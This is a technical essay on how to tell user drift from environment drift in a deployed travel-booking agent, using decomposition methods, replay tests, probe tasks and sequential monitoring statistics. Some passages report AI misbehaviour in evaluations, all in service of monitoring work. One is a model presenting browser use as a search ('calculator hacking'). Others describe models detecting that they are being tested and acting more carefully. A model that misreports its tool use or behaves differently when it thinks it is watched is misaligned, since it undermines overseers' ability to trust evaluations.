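One test of the method used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model was trained on data from hospitals in the Midwest of the United States and applied to hospitals in the South. Some older patients had been removed from the Midwestern data to create a known difference in age. The model's Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a higher score is worse. It rose by 0.0366 in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of the rise, or 29.5%, to the age distribution. Adding older patients to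 the training data then reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%.

The experiment is good evidence that the method can find a shift that matters, but weaker evidence that 29.5% is the right share. The regions also differed in ways that Zhang and colleagues had not created, and nobody knows the true effects of those differences.

Writing the probability of an agent's trace as a product of probabilities already provides most of a causal graph. In principle, a developer could treat users, the environment and the system as three players, in the game-theory sense, and divide the rise in failures among them.

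Ordinary logs don't meet the method's conditions. The method requires data on every variable in the graph, but logs don't record the user's intent or the environment's hidden state. It also requires that everything that happens in month 2 could have happened in month 1. A new error message from a payment site breaks this condition, because reweighting the month 1 data can't add a message that never appeared in them.

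Long traces cause a further problem because a trace's weight is the product of one factor for each changed step. If each of 20 steps is 1.3 times as likely under the new conditions as under the old ones, the trace gets a weight of 1.3²⁰, or about 190. A few unusual traces can then dominate the result. Zhang and colleagues observed some instability in their weights even without long sequences of actions.

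### Which details of a request matter

A developer may know that a rise in failures comes mainly from the inputs without knowing which details of the inputs are responsible. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to look for those details without a full causal graph. The analyst only has to divide the variables into baseline ones, such as age and sex, and the rest.

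Their method first splits the change in performance into three parts, which come from the baseline variables, the other inputs, and the relation between inputs and outcome. For each of the last two parts, it then scores individual variables by how well a hypothetical shift in that variable alone would reproduce the pattern of performance changes across different kinds of cases. It uses Shapley values to combine the scores for different sets of variables.

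Feng and colleagues applied it to two models whose accuracy had dropped by almost the same amount.

| | Hospital readmission | Public health insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on | All kinds of patients at one hospital | People in Nebraska |
| Applied to | Heart failure patients there | People in Louisiana |
| Accuracy | Fell from 70% to 53% | Fell from 84% to 66% |
| Main cause | Different inputs | Different relation between inputs and outcome |
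| Leading variables | Two diagnoses, one of them drug-related | Annual income |

The size of a drop is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Comparing the average of each variable wouldn't have helped much either, because nearly all the averages differed between the two groups of patients. Feng and colleagues' method singled out two diagnoses, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental illness or substance use in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients report current or past substance use. Even with 3,750 observations in each group, there wasn't enough data to tell which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

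A travel assistant's developer could use such a ranking to decide which categories to divide. If payment size explained most of the pattern, the developer would split payments by size and rerun the simpler calculation. This works only for recorded details. Feng and colleagues warn that a variable may also appear responsible for a changed relation because people measured or defined the outcome differently, or because another variable affecting the outcome is missing.

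Lyu and colleagues approach the same problem by keeping the old model and looking for the smallest correction that makes it fit the new data. If a correction that uses only income works well, the change in the relation probably involves income. To apply this to an agent, somebody would again have to turn each request into columns first.

### What carries over to agents

None of these experiments involved an agent. Their inputs were mostly columns in a table, such as age or income, and their outcomes were recorded facts, such as whether a patient died. An agent's logs contain requests in ordinary language, and another model usually scores the outcomes.

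Text makes the overlap condition much harder to meet. A classifier that reads raw requests could identify the month from the travel dates alone, since people book for November in October and for December in November. Almost no requests would then seem to overlap, leaving DISDE with hardly any on which to compare error rates. Seegmiller and Preum note that language has no fixed list of features whose frequencies one could compare, so any measure of overlap relies on a substitute, such as embeddings. Measured by MAUVE scores, chatbot requests overlapped far more between periods than between regions, so this problem should affect comparisons between months less than comparisons between countries.

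A coarser description of the requests produces more overlap but hides differences that affect failure. Cai and colleagues found this trade-off in models that classify land use from satellite images. An ordinary neural network lost accuracy on images from later years and a different mix of regions, and DISDE attributed almost all of the loss to changes in the images. A second network had learned to describe images in a way that made the two datasets hard to tell apart. It was no more accurate on the later images, but DISDE attributed 5.29 points of its loss to a changed relation, compared with −0.04 points for the ordinary network. The world had changed in the same way for both networks, but they also made different errors, so their descriptions of the images may not account for the whole difference. An embedding that leaves out the size of a payment could plausibly have a similar effect and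 make user drift look like environment drift.

A reasonable compromise is to have a model record a few details of each request, such as the amount, whether the user has paid the recipient before, the number of stops and the days until departure. This turns text into the kind of table that the published methods require. Grouping similar requests can suggest which details to record. The list has to stay short, because 20 yes-or-no details allow more than a million combinations, and most of them would never occur in both months.

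When another model scores the traces, a change in that judge model can also raise the reported failure rate, and none of the formulas separates this cause from the others. Suppose 1.8% of tasks contain a harmful error and the judge detects 90% of these errors. If a new judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless tasks instead of 1%, the reported rate rises from about 2.6% to 4.6% for the same traces. Harmful errors are so rare that the new judge's false alarms outnumber them. If the new judge raises false alarms equally often for all kinds of task, the rise will appear as a rate effect in every category.

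The developer can check for this by running both judges on the same traces, as with a new classifier for requests. Appel and colleagues ran their old and new classifiers on the same conversations from August. The new one classified 49% of them as automation, and the old one 45%. The rise they were studying was still significant, but the change of classifier had made it look larger. Even an unchanged judge can become less accurate if, for example, a redesigned payment page makes the traces harder to read.

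Wholly new requests are best left out of both effects. A developer could report the mix and rate effects for tasks that occurred in both months, and separately report how many failures came from the new requests. Adding those failures to the mix effect would mean assuming that the agent would also have failed at these requests in month 1, which the developer can't confirm from the logs.

For most developers, Kitagawa's calculation with carefully chosen categories is probably more useful than the newer methods. Anyone on the team can check it and easily repeat it with different categories to see whether the conclusion changes. If grouping payments by size shrinks the rate effect from 1.25 points to 0.2, the original figure was poor evidence of environment drift. If the effect stays near 1.25 points under several sensible groupings, a change in the environment or the system is more likely,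 though some other detail the categories don't capture could still be responsible.

Agents have one advantage over the models in these experiments, because their traces record the environment's responses as well as the request and the outcome. Suppose harmful errors rise from the 12th of the month, only for payments through one provider, and that provider's checkout page also changed on the 12th. Users of just that provider are unlikely to have started making riskier requests on the same day, so the match in date and provider is much better evidence of environment drift than a monthly rate effect. But it can't show that the page change caused the errors if the developer also released a new version of the agent for that provider on the 12th, perhaps in response to the redesign. The logs would then contain no tasks that combine the new page with the old version, and the developer would have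 to create some by replaying old requests or running probe tasks.

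## Which tests separate the two causes?

A developer can separate user drift from environment drift by holding one fixed while the other varies. Ordinary logs don't allow this, because each month's requests ran only against that month's websites. The developer therefore has to run new requests in the old environment and old requests in the new one, keeping the agent the same throughout.

Two explanations fitted the logs equally well when the travel assistant's rate of harmful errors rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Either the sites had changed while users also made more payments, or the sites were the same and users had moved to riskier bookings and payments that the developer's categories hid. The explanations predict different results for the missing combinations:

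| | If the environment has changed | If only hidden types of request have moved |
|---|---|---|
| Old requests, old environment | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| New requests, old environment | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Old requests, new environment | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| New requests, new environment | 4.1% | 4.1% |

The logs supply only the first and last rows, which are the same in both columns. If the sites have changed, the new requests fail less often on the old sites, and the old requests fail more often on the new ones. If only the requests have changed, each set of requests fails as often on the old sites as on the new ones.

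The developer could already calculate the 2.6% and 2.8% figures from the logs, but only by assuming that a typical payment in the second month was like a typical payment in the first. Running the actual requests removes the need for this assumption, because each request includes its amount, its recipient and everything else that makes it hard, even if nobody recorded those details as a category.

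Real results will often fall between the two columns. If the new requests gave 3.3% in the old environment and the old requests gave 2.3% in the new one, both causes would have contributed, the requests more than the environment.

Rerunning the old requests in the old environment is also better than taking that figure from the logs. If the rerun gives 2.5% instead of 1.8%, the test itself is causing errors, which probably affect the other combinations too.

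Some requests need adjusting before they can run in another month. A flight on October 12 can't be booked in November, so the developer has to move the date. *RMSWeb* (2026), a study of how to train web agents, did this for flight and hotel tasks on live sites, applying the same date change for every model it tested. For the travel assistant, the new date should also resemble the old one, because a flight just before Christmas is harder to book than one in mid-October.

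### Four tools

| Tool | Held fixed | Free to vary | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily probe tasks on live sites | Requests and agent | Environment | Keeping the tasks up to date |
| Replay of old requests on live sites | Requests and agent | Environment | Storing personal data; preventing real payments |
| Replay of new requests in a stored copy | Environment and agent | Requests | Making copies before anyone needs them |
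| Frozen agent alongside the current one | Mix of requests, and environment | Version of the agent | Exposing some users to old flaws |

A *probe task* is a fixed task that the developer writes and the agent runs repeatedly. The idea comes from ordinary software. *Synthetic Monitoring* (2017), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes regularly running some of an application's automated tests against the live system. Every morning, the travel assistant might have to find the cheapest direct flight from Madrid to Lisbon departing in three weeks and continue as far as the payment page. Users can't affect the result, so if the agent hasn't changed, a lasting fall in the success rate suggests that the environment has.

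That condition is easy to overlook. *PRISM* (2026), a system for maintaining the prompts of business chatbots, reruns all its tests every day. When a test that used to pass starts to fail, PRISM treats this as drift in the language model and drafts a new prompt for a person to approve. If the travel assistant's developer did the same with tests on live websites, they might rewrite the prompt to compensate for a broken checkout page. That would add a system change to the environment drift and make both harder to find.

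Probe tasks take few resources to run and give an approximate date for a change, but they cover only situations the developer thought of. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running reliable services, artificial traffic can cover a program's code well while poorly covering the states a system gets into during real use.

*Replay* means running recorded requests again under chosen conditions. It covers real situations in the proportions in which they occurred. However, the developer has to keep users' requests, and often the account details the agent needed, which reduces users' privacy in a way that probe tasks don't.

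Replaying a whole task can also be expensive and hard to interpret. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on how agents manage long records of their own work, notes that later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. Its method keeps the recorded steps up to one decision, edits only what the model sees at that point, and samples the next action several times with and without the edit. The travel assistant's developer could test a single checkout page this way. They would keep the trace up to that page fixed, show the old page in half the runs and the new one in the other half, and count how often the agent charged the wrong card for each version.

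Repeated runs differ by chance even when nothing has changed. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for explaining agents' failures, therefore scores each altered replay against a placebo replay at the same step.

A developer can detect a system change by keeping a frozen earlier version of the agent running. The developer sends a small random share of requests, say 5%, to the old version and the rest to the current one, so both handle the same mix of users and the same websites on the same days. If only the current version's error rate has risen, the developer's own changes are the likely cause, but if both rates have risen equally, the cause is outside the agent. Google tests new releases in a similar way, except that it sends the small share to the new version. It prefers this to comparing error rates before and after a release because so much else changes over time.

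Users who get the old version also get any flaws the developer has since fixed. After an important safety fix, it would be better to run the old version only on replayed requests.

A frozen agent may still change if another company supplies its model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that requested a single token from 189 commercial model endpoints every hour and recorded the probabilities returned. Over more than four months, it detected 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be stable. A developer can run the same inexpensive check on its own supplier, or avoid supplier changes by running an open model on its own computers.

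### How faithful is a copy of the environment?

A developer needs stored copies of old websites to run new requests against them. The simplest copy is a file of recorded responses. A fuller one includes the site's software and data, as in SkillShift-Bench, but an airline or bank is unlikely to share those. Either way, the developer has to make copies regularly, before it knows whether the environment will change.

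Copies also leave out live content, such as seat availability, and less obvious things that can matter. *WebForge* (2026) reviews tests for browser agents and concludes that none of them is highly realistic, reproducible and scalable at once.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 situations in a test environment where tools fail at random. They restored each snapshot five times and continued from it with a fixed program in place of a model. The five continuations always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. When the snapshots included that position, the continuations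 matched the original run in all 24 situations.

Agreement between two restored copies therefore doesn't show that either is faithful. The developer has to compare a copy with the live run.

How close the match must be depends on the question. Someone investigating why one payment went wrong may need an exact replay. For an error rate over thousands of tasks, it's enough that tools fail as often in the copy as on the live site, even if at different moments. In the snapshot experiment, the final grade never changed, but the test used a fixed program that retried failed calls, and a real agent might react differently.

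Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, show how much the result of a replay depends on which outputs are compared. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced all the printed text, the database changes and the test's verdict. When they ignored the printed text, 66 runs matched. Most mismatches were differences in messages about expired logins. Resetting the random number generator before every step raised the number of runs that matched on all three from 42 to 68. Liu and Lu caution that ignoring the text is safe only when the actions are fixed, because a live agent could read a different message and do something else.

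The best available precaution is to test each copy on the day the developer makes it. If the assistant's error rate on that day's requests is 1.8% on live sites and 1.9% in the copy, the copy is probably good enough for this purpose. The check can't help with sites missing from the copy, so the developer has to exclude requests that need them, such as the new cruise bookings, from the comparison.

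### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The largest published test of replay comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimate before release how often a new model will misbehave once people use it. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of a tool. After release, they run the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were.

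The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For the last model, GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before they looked at the outcomes. They analysed the earlier releases in retrospect.

The researchers compared Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases across three releases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, for which the forecasts were fixed in advance. Deployment Simulation predicted all four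 correctly and Challenging Prompts two, which fits the overall pattern but is a small sample.

On average, the method predicted GPT-5.4's exact rates no better than the assumption that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. It was more useful for the 11 categories that changed a lot, where it came closer than that assumption in 8.

Williams and colleagues built the method to compare models, so they hold the conversations fixed and change the model. To diagnose drift, a developer would keep the model fixed and change the conversations or the environment. Their analysis of their own errors does something close to this, by separating two sources:

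- To measure error from the *simulated environment*, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period in use and compared the result with its real rate. The model and the conversations were the right ones, so any difference had to come from the simulation.
- To measure error from *changed user traffic*, they ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulation on conversations from GPT-5.2's period and from its own. Any difference had to come from the conversations.

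The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environmental error arose because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since corrected. Tools that depend on a changing outside world are harder to simulate.

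The traffic error corresponds fairly well to user drift, though some of the error may come from a system change, because the conversations also contain replies from the earlier model. The environmental error measures how far the simulation differs from the real environment at one time, so it isn't drift. But a developer who compared a copy of the old websites with the new live ones could easily mistake this error for environment drift.

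In the travel assistant example, the new environment raises the error rate for the old requests from 1.8% to 2.8%, a factor of about 1.6. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's median error at a factor of 1.5, so an ordinary simulation error could hide the whole effect or create a false one. The best protection is to copy both environments in the same way and run all four combinations of old and new requests and environments in those copies. Flaws that affect all four equally then mostly cancel out.

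Williams and colleagues also found that, for a typical category, rates varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. Updates to the product's instructions may explain some of this variation, but the finding suggests that monitoring should continue between releases.

Agents use more tools than ChatGPT conversations do. For a harder test, Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's employees, with a language model imitating the tools. Another model was then given a real and a simulated ending and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when the imitator had access to the original results, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of outside services.

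A travel developer could use such an imitator as a copy of the environment, giving it October's records in one run and November's in another. It would work best for calls that appear in those records. For other calls it has to generate a plausible response, which may look as if it came from a working website when the real one is broken.

### Payments and messages

Replay can't safely repeat actions that affect other people. Google warns that artificial traffic in a billing system could lead card companies to charge real customers. Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms they wanted to predict.

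A reasonable solution is to let the agent read live sites but intercept any call that pays, books or sends a message. The developer returns a simulated confirmation and scores the call the agent tried to make. Most of the travel assistant's harmful errors would show up in these calls, because each call contains the amount, the card and the recipient.

Interception misses anything that happens after the click, such as a fee that a site adds without showing it first. The developer can catch this by including a few real purchases among the probe tasks, such as refundable tickets bought on its own account. Thousands of replayed searches, even though they only read pages, could exceed an airline's traffic limit and cause errors for real users, so the developer should spread them out.

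### When the next message depends on the last reply

A recorded conversation may stop making sense when it is replayed if the agent answers differently. Suppose the agent originally asked which card to use, and the user replied "the blue one". If the agent asks about departure times in the replay instead, the recorded reply doesn't answer the question.

Deployment Simulation avoids this by regenerating only one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns, but this result may not apply to an agent whose users often correct it partway through a task. Still, an agent can do a lot between two user messages, so replaying one turn may cover an entire search and booking.

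A developer can also have a language model play the user, as in τ-bench. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how realistic this is by having 451 people play the customer in 165 of τ-bench's tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100 for resemblance to real people, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave too much information at the start. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

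Using the same simulator for all four combinations removes any bias that is equal in each, but the simulator's bias may differ between them. For example, a real user who sees the wrong card on the screen may stop the payment, while a simulated user lets it through, so the simulation would exaggerate the harm from a redesigned checkout page. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found that simulated users were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English. If the mix of people using an agent changes, some of the measured effect could therefore come from the simulator's uneven quality. Single-turn replay of real messages seems the safer default. Developers can supplement it with simulated users if they check those results against a sample of real conversations.

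### Probe tasks that go out of date

Fixed tasks on live websites go out of date quickly. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) found that 47% of the tasks in an older collection, Mind2Web, had become invalid or had outdated reference solutions. *WebFovea* (2026) tested an agent on 100 public tasks and found that 13 of the reference answers no longer matched the live site or used a different definition. A developer who trusted those answers would mark some correct work as failed.

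Repairing the tasks can make the test easier. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) describes how different companies updated the same set of web tasks. One excluded 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult. Another changed a search for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe to accept any with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier. An agent's score can rise after such repairs even if neither the agent nor the websites have improved.

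An outdated task is partly a useful signal for monitoring, because something in the environment must have changed. The developer needs to know whether the agent is now failing at a possible task or the task has become impossible. *PersonaTrail* (2026) describes an inexpensive test. It first replays recorded click sequences, which requires no language model, and keeps the task if at least three of them still reach the right page. Otherwise, a strong model attempts the task with the correct target spelled out. If the model succeeds, the site has probably changed its layout but kept the function. If it fails, the task may no longer be possible.

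*WebFovea* suggests saving a dated screenshot with each reference answer so a later reader can see what the site contained at the time. When a task needs replacing, the developer can run the old and new versions side by side for a while if the old one still works. Otherwise, the developer should calculate trends only from tasks that stayed the same.

### Models and websites that recognise a test

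A model may behave more carefully when its input looks like a test. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. Replaying real requests reduces the problem considerably. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort traces into tests and real use. It labelled about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the traces from each group of traditional evaluations.

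Agents are harder to fool into treating a replay as real use when their tools are simulated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% of the original traces, which came from several models. Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed this awareness, the reduction was about 57%, so expressed awareness doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result. The check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't write down.

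An agent's suspicion that it is being tested may also depend on the environment. A commenter under the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* observed that tool errors and unexpected changes to files lead models to mention being tested, in real use as well as in simulations. A broken website could therefore make an agent more cautious and hide some of the harm that environment drift would otherwise cause. Measuring how often the agent mentions being tested in each of the four combinations would at least show whether the comparison is fair.

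Websites can detect tests too. In *RMSWeb*, one browser setting triggered the Cambridge Dictionary site's bot defences, so the researchers had to run the 43 tasks for that site separately, without the setting. If the travel assistant's probe tasks run from a new account on an unusual network, a payment site may block them while real users' payments go through. The developer would then detect environment drift that doesn't affect real users. Running the probes with the same browser and network as the live agent, and from accounts with some ordinary history, makes this less likely.

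## How much data does it take to detect a change?

Replay, probe tasks and ordinary logs all produce error rates, which vary by chance even when neither the agent nor the websites have changed. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay* is the number of tasks between a real change and the alarm. Making a monitor more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

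### Comparing two periods

Suppose the travel assistant handles 10,000 tasks a day and, on average, sends one deposit a day to a fraudster. The developer wants to know whether this rate of 1 in 10,000 has doubled. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates before and after, a standard formula gives the number of scored tasks the developer needs in each period:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

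The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real doubling four times out of five. The table applies the formula to several changes.

| Change to detect | Tasks or runs in each period |
|---|---|
| Probe-task success falls from 95% to 90% | 430 |
| All harmful errors rise from 1.8% to 4.1% | 850 |
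| Deposits to fraudsters rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| The same rise, scored by a model that misses 10% of these deposits and wrongly flags 1% of other tasks | 20 million |

For the deposits, 235,000 tasks is about 24 days of traffic before the change and 24 days after. The developer would expect about 24 bad deposits in the first period and 47 in the second. Detecting a doubling of any rare harm takes roughly 24 cases in the first period, so a harm ten times rarer requires ten times as many tasks.

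A period without incidents is weak evidence that a rare harm hasn't become more common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives how much evidence a test without failures provides. By that formula, the assistant would have to complete about 23,000 tasks in a row without a bad deposit to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower rate. Even at the lower rate, it would manage this only about 10% of the time.

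Probe tasks need far fewer runs, especially if the agent nearly always passes them. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses a similar formula for repeated runs of a model and finds that detecting a five-point difference near a 50% success rate takes about 1,600 runs on each side. The figure of 430 assumes that the runs are independent. If 20 probe runs fail because an airline's site is down for an hour, the developer has observed only one outage.

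### Why daily checks raise false alarms

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test on a date chosen in advance. A developer with a dashboard is more likely to run the test every day and act the first time the result is significant. Each additional check raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the effect for medical trials in which researchers repeatedly test the data collected so far:

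| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Repeating a test enough times makes a false alarm certain, and testing only the most recent data can be worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a monitor that ran a test with a 5% false alarm rate on a moving window after every new observation. The monitor gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

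Pocock's remedy is to make each test stricter. With ten tests, a significance level of about 1% for each keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. Researchers have to decide in advance how many tests to run, which is reasonable for a trial but awkward for an agent that may stay in use indefinitely.

### CUSUM, step by step

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method designed for continuous checking. It keeps a running score *W* and updates it after every task:

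*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

Here ℓₙ is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the probability of the latest result if the harm rate has risen, divided by its probability if the rate is normal. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the weights for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a hospital patient suffered an adverse event. For a rise in bad deposits from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the method works like this:

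1. The score starts at 0.
2. A bad deposit is twice as likely at the higher rate, so it adds log 2, or 0.693.
3. A task without one is very slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it subtracts 0.0001.
4. If the score would fall below 0, it stays at 0.
5. When the score reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

It takes about 6,900 harmless tasks to cancel one bad deposit's effect on the score. At the normal rate, bad deposits are 10,000 tasks apart on average, so the score keeps returning to 0. At the doubled rate, they are 5,000 tasks apart on average, so the score tends to climb.

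The threshold determines the balance between false alarms and delay. These are the averages for the assistant, starting from a score of 0:

| Threshold | Tasks until a false alarm | Tasks until detection, once the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 690,000 (69 days) | 59,000 (6 days) |
| 4 | 2.1 million (207 days) | 84,000 (8 days) |
| 5 | 5.9 million (590 days) | 110,000 (11 days) |

Raising the threshold by 1 makes false alarms about three times rarer and adds only two or three days to the delay. A threshold of 4 or 5 therefore seems sensible here, unless each day of delay would do serious harm.

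CUSUM's advantage over the 235,000-task comparison comes partly from treating the normal rate as known, whereas the comparison has to estimate it from the first period. With a known normal rate, a single test would need only about 99,000 tasks. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) report in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that a slight variant of CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate. That result requires independent observations and known probabilities before and after the change, but a developer will rarely know how large a rise to expect.

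### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. *Anytime-valid* tests limit the chance of ever raising one. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes tests of this kind that let the user stop at any moment, even one not planned in advance.

One way to understand them is as a series of bets. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before each task, bets that the harm rate has risen. If the rate is normal, the odds are fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average and, by Ville's inequality, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the developer raises an alarm only at 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% over the whole life of the monitor, however often anyone checks the stake.

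For the deposits, the simplest bet doubles the stake after each bad deposit and shrinks it by 0.01% after any other task. CUSUM's score is the logarithm of the same stake, except that CUSUM resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1. CUSUM doesn't have the same guarantee because each reset adds money that the bets didn't win.

Without top-ups, the test takes longer to detect a change that follows a long quiet period. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates detection time by dividing the logarithm of the required stake by the average information in each observation. For the assistant, this gives about 78,000 tasks if the rate has already doubled when monitoring starts. If the doubling comes after 100,000 normal tasks, the stake will typically have shrunk to about 0.05, and detection will take about twice as long. More cautious bets shrink the stake less in quiet periods but grow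 it more slowly after a change.

Li's simulations suggest that a test with this guarantee can still detect small changes. An anytime-valid test gave false alarms in 3% of streams, compared with 75% for the repeated 5% test on the same data, and it detected 97% of a set of subtle real changes. An older method related to CUSUM, with its threshold tuned on unchanged data, gave false alarms in 8% of streams but detected only 8% of the same changes.

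### Finer categories give better attribution but slower detection

To learn which types of request are causing a rise in harm, a developer could monitor each type separately. Suppose the assistant's traffic divides evenly into 50 types. Detecting a doubling in the rate of harm within each type, from 1 to 2 in 10,000 tasks, still takes 235,000 tasks of that type both before and after the change. Across all 50 types, that is almost 12 million tasks in each period. At 10,000 tasks a day, each period would last more than three years.

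Running fifty tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one gives a false alarm at the 5% level. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 50 and run each test at 0.1%, which raises the total to about 26 million tasks in each period.

Finer categories therefore improve attribution but slow the detection of a general rise. They can speed up detection when only one category has changed. If the rate doubles in just one of the 50 types, the overall rate rises only from 1 to 1.02 in 10,000, and detecting that from the total would take about 400 million tasks in each period. Li observed this dilution in experiments where quality fell in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall, while one that tracked each topic separately detected it with the same labelling budget.

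A *risk-adjusted* CUSUM avoids some of this trade-off. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a version for hospitals that weights each outcome by the patient's expected risk. The method pools all patients without counting the arrival of sicker patients as a decline in care.

With the assistant's earlier error rates of 0.5% for simple bookings and 14% for large payments, a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of harm subtracts about 0.005 from the score for each harmless simple booking and about 0.13 for each harmless large payment. If users switch to large payments and these are no riskier than before, the larger deductions offset the extra errors, so the score tends to rise only if tasks go wrong more often than their recorded details predict. As with a rate effect, such a rise doesn't identify the cause.

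A practical arrangement would be to run one risk-adjusted monitor for all tasks and a few separate monitors for categories that could cause severe harm, such as payments to strangers. After an alarm, the developer can look through the finer categories for clues and test the most likely explanation by replay.

### A few human labels and many model labels

All these calculations assume that somebody can tell which tasks caused harm. Having people check every task is too expensive, and if a model checks them, its mistakes can obscure a rare harm, as the 20 million in the first table shows. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines labels from people with labels from a model.

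Suppose a model labels 1,500 tasks and finds errors in 5% of them. People label another 100 tasks and find errors in 7%, while the model finds errors in 4% of the same 100. The model's error rate is three points too low on these tasks, so the method adds three points to the model's 5% and estimates an error rate of 8%. The method can also give the model's labels less weight when past data show that they predict people's labels poorly. The estimate is correct on average however bad the model is, but a better model makes it less variable.

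The method then averages all the estimates since monitoring began and calculates a lower bound on the true average that is valid at every step. It raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate plus a tolerance set by the developer. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the developer chooses. Most of their experiments used a fairly loose limit of 25%. In a separate check with a limit of 15%, the measured false-alarm rate stayed below the limit throughout.

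In one experiment, a small language model answered questions from several standard tests. At each step, a monitor received one human-labelled answer and 15 answers labelled by another model. Questions that the small model couldn't answer correctly began to arrive at step 200. The average error since the start exceeded the permitted level at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at about step 500. A monitor that used only the human labels raised an alarm at about step 530.

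The model's labels therefore cut about 30 steps from a 250-step delay, a useful but modest improvement. A stronger labelling model helped more. The alarm came at about step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and at about step 509 with a much smaller model. In an image-recognition test, the error exceeded the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800.

Because the method averages over all past steps, it detects a change more slowly after a long good record. In the question-answering test, the true average crossed the limit after 200 good steps followed by 80 bad ones. After 2,000 good steps, the same change would take about 800 bad steps to cross it. A developer could restart the monitor every month, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm.

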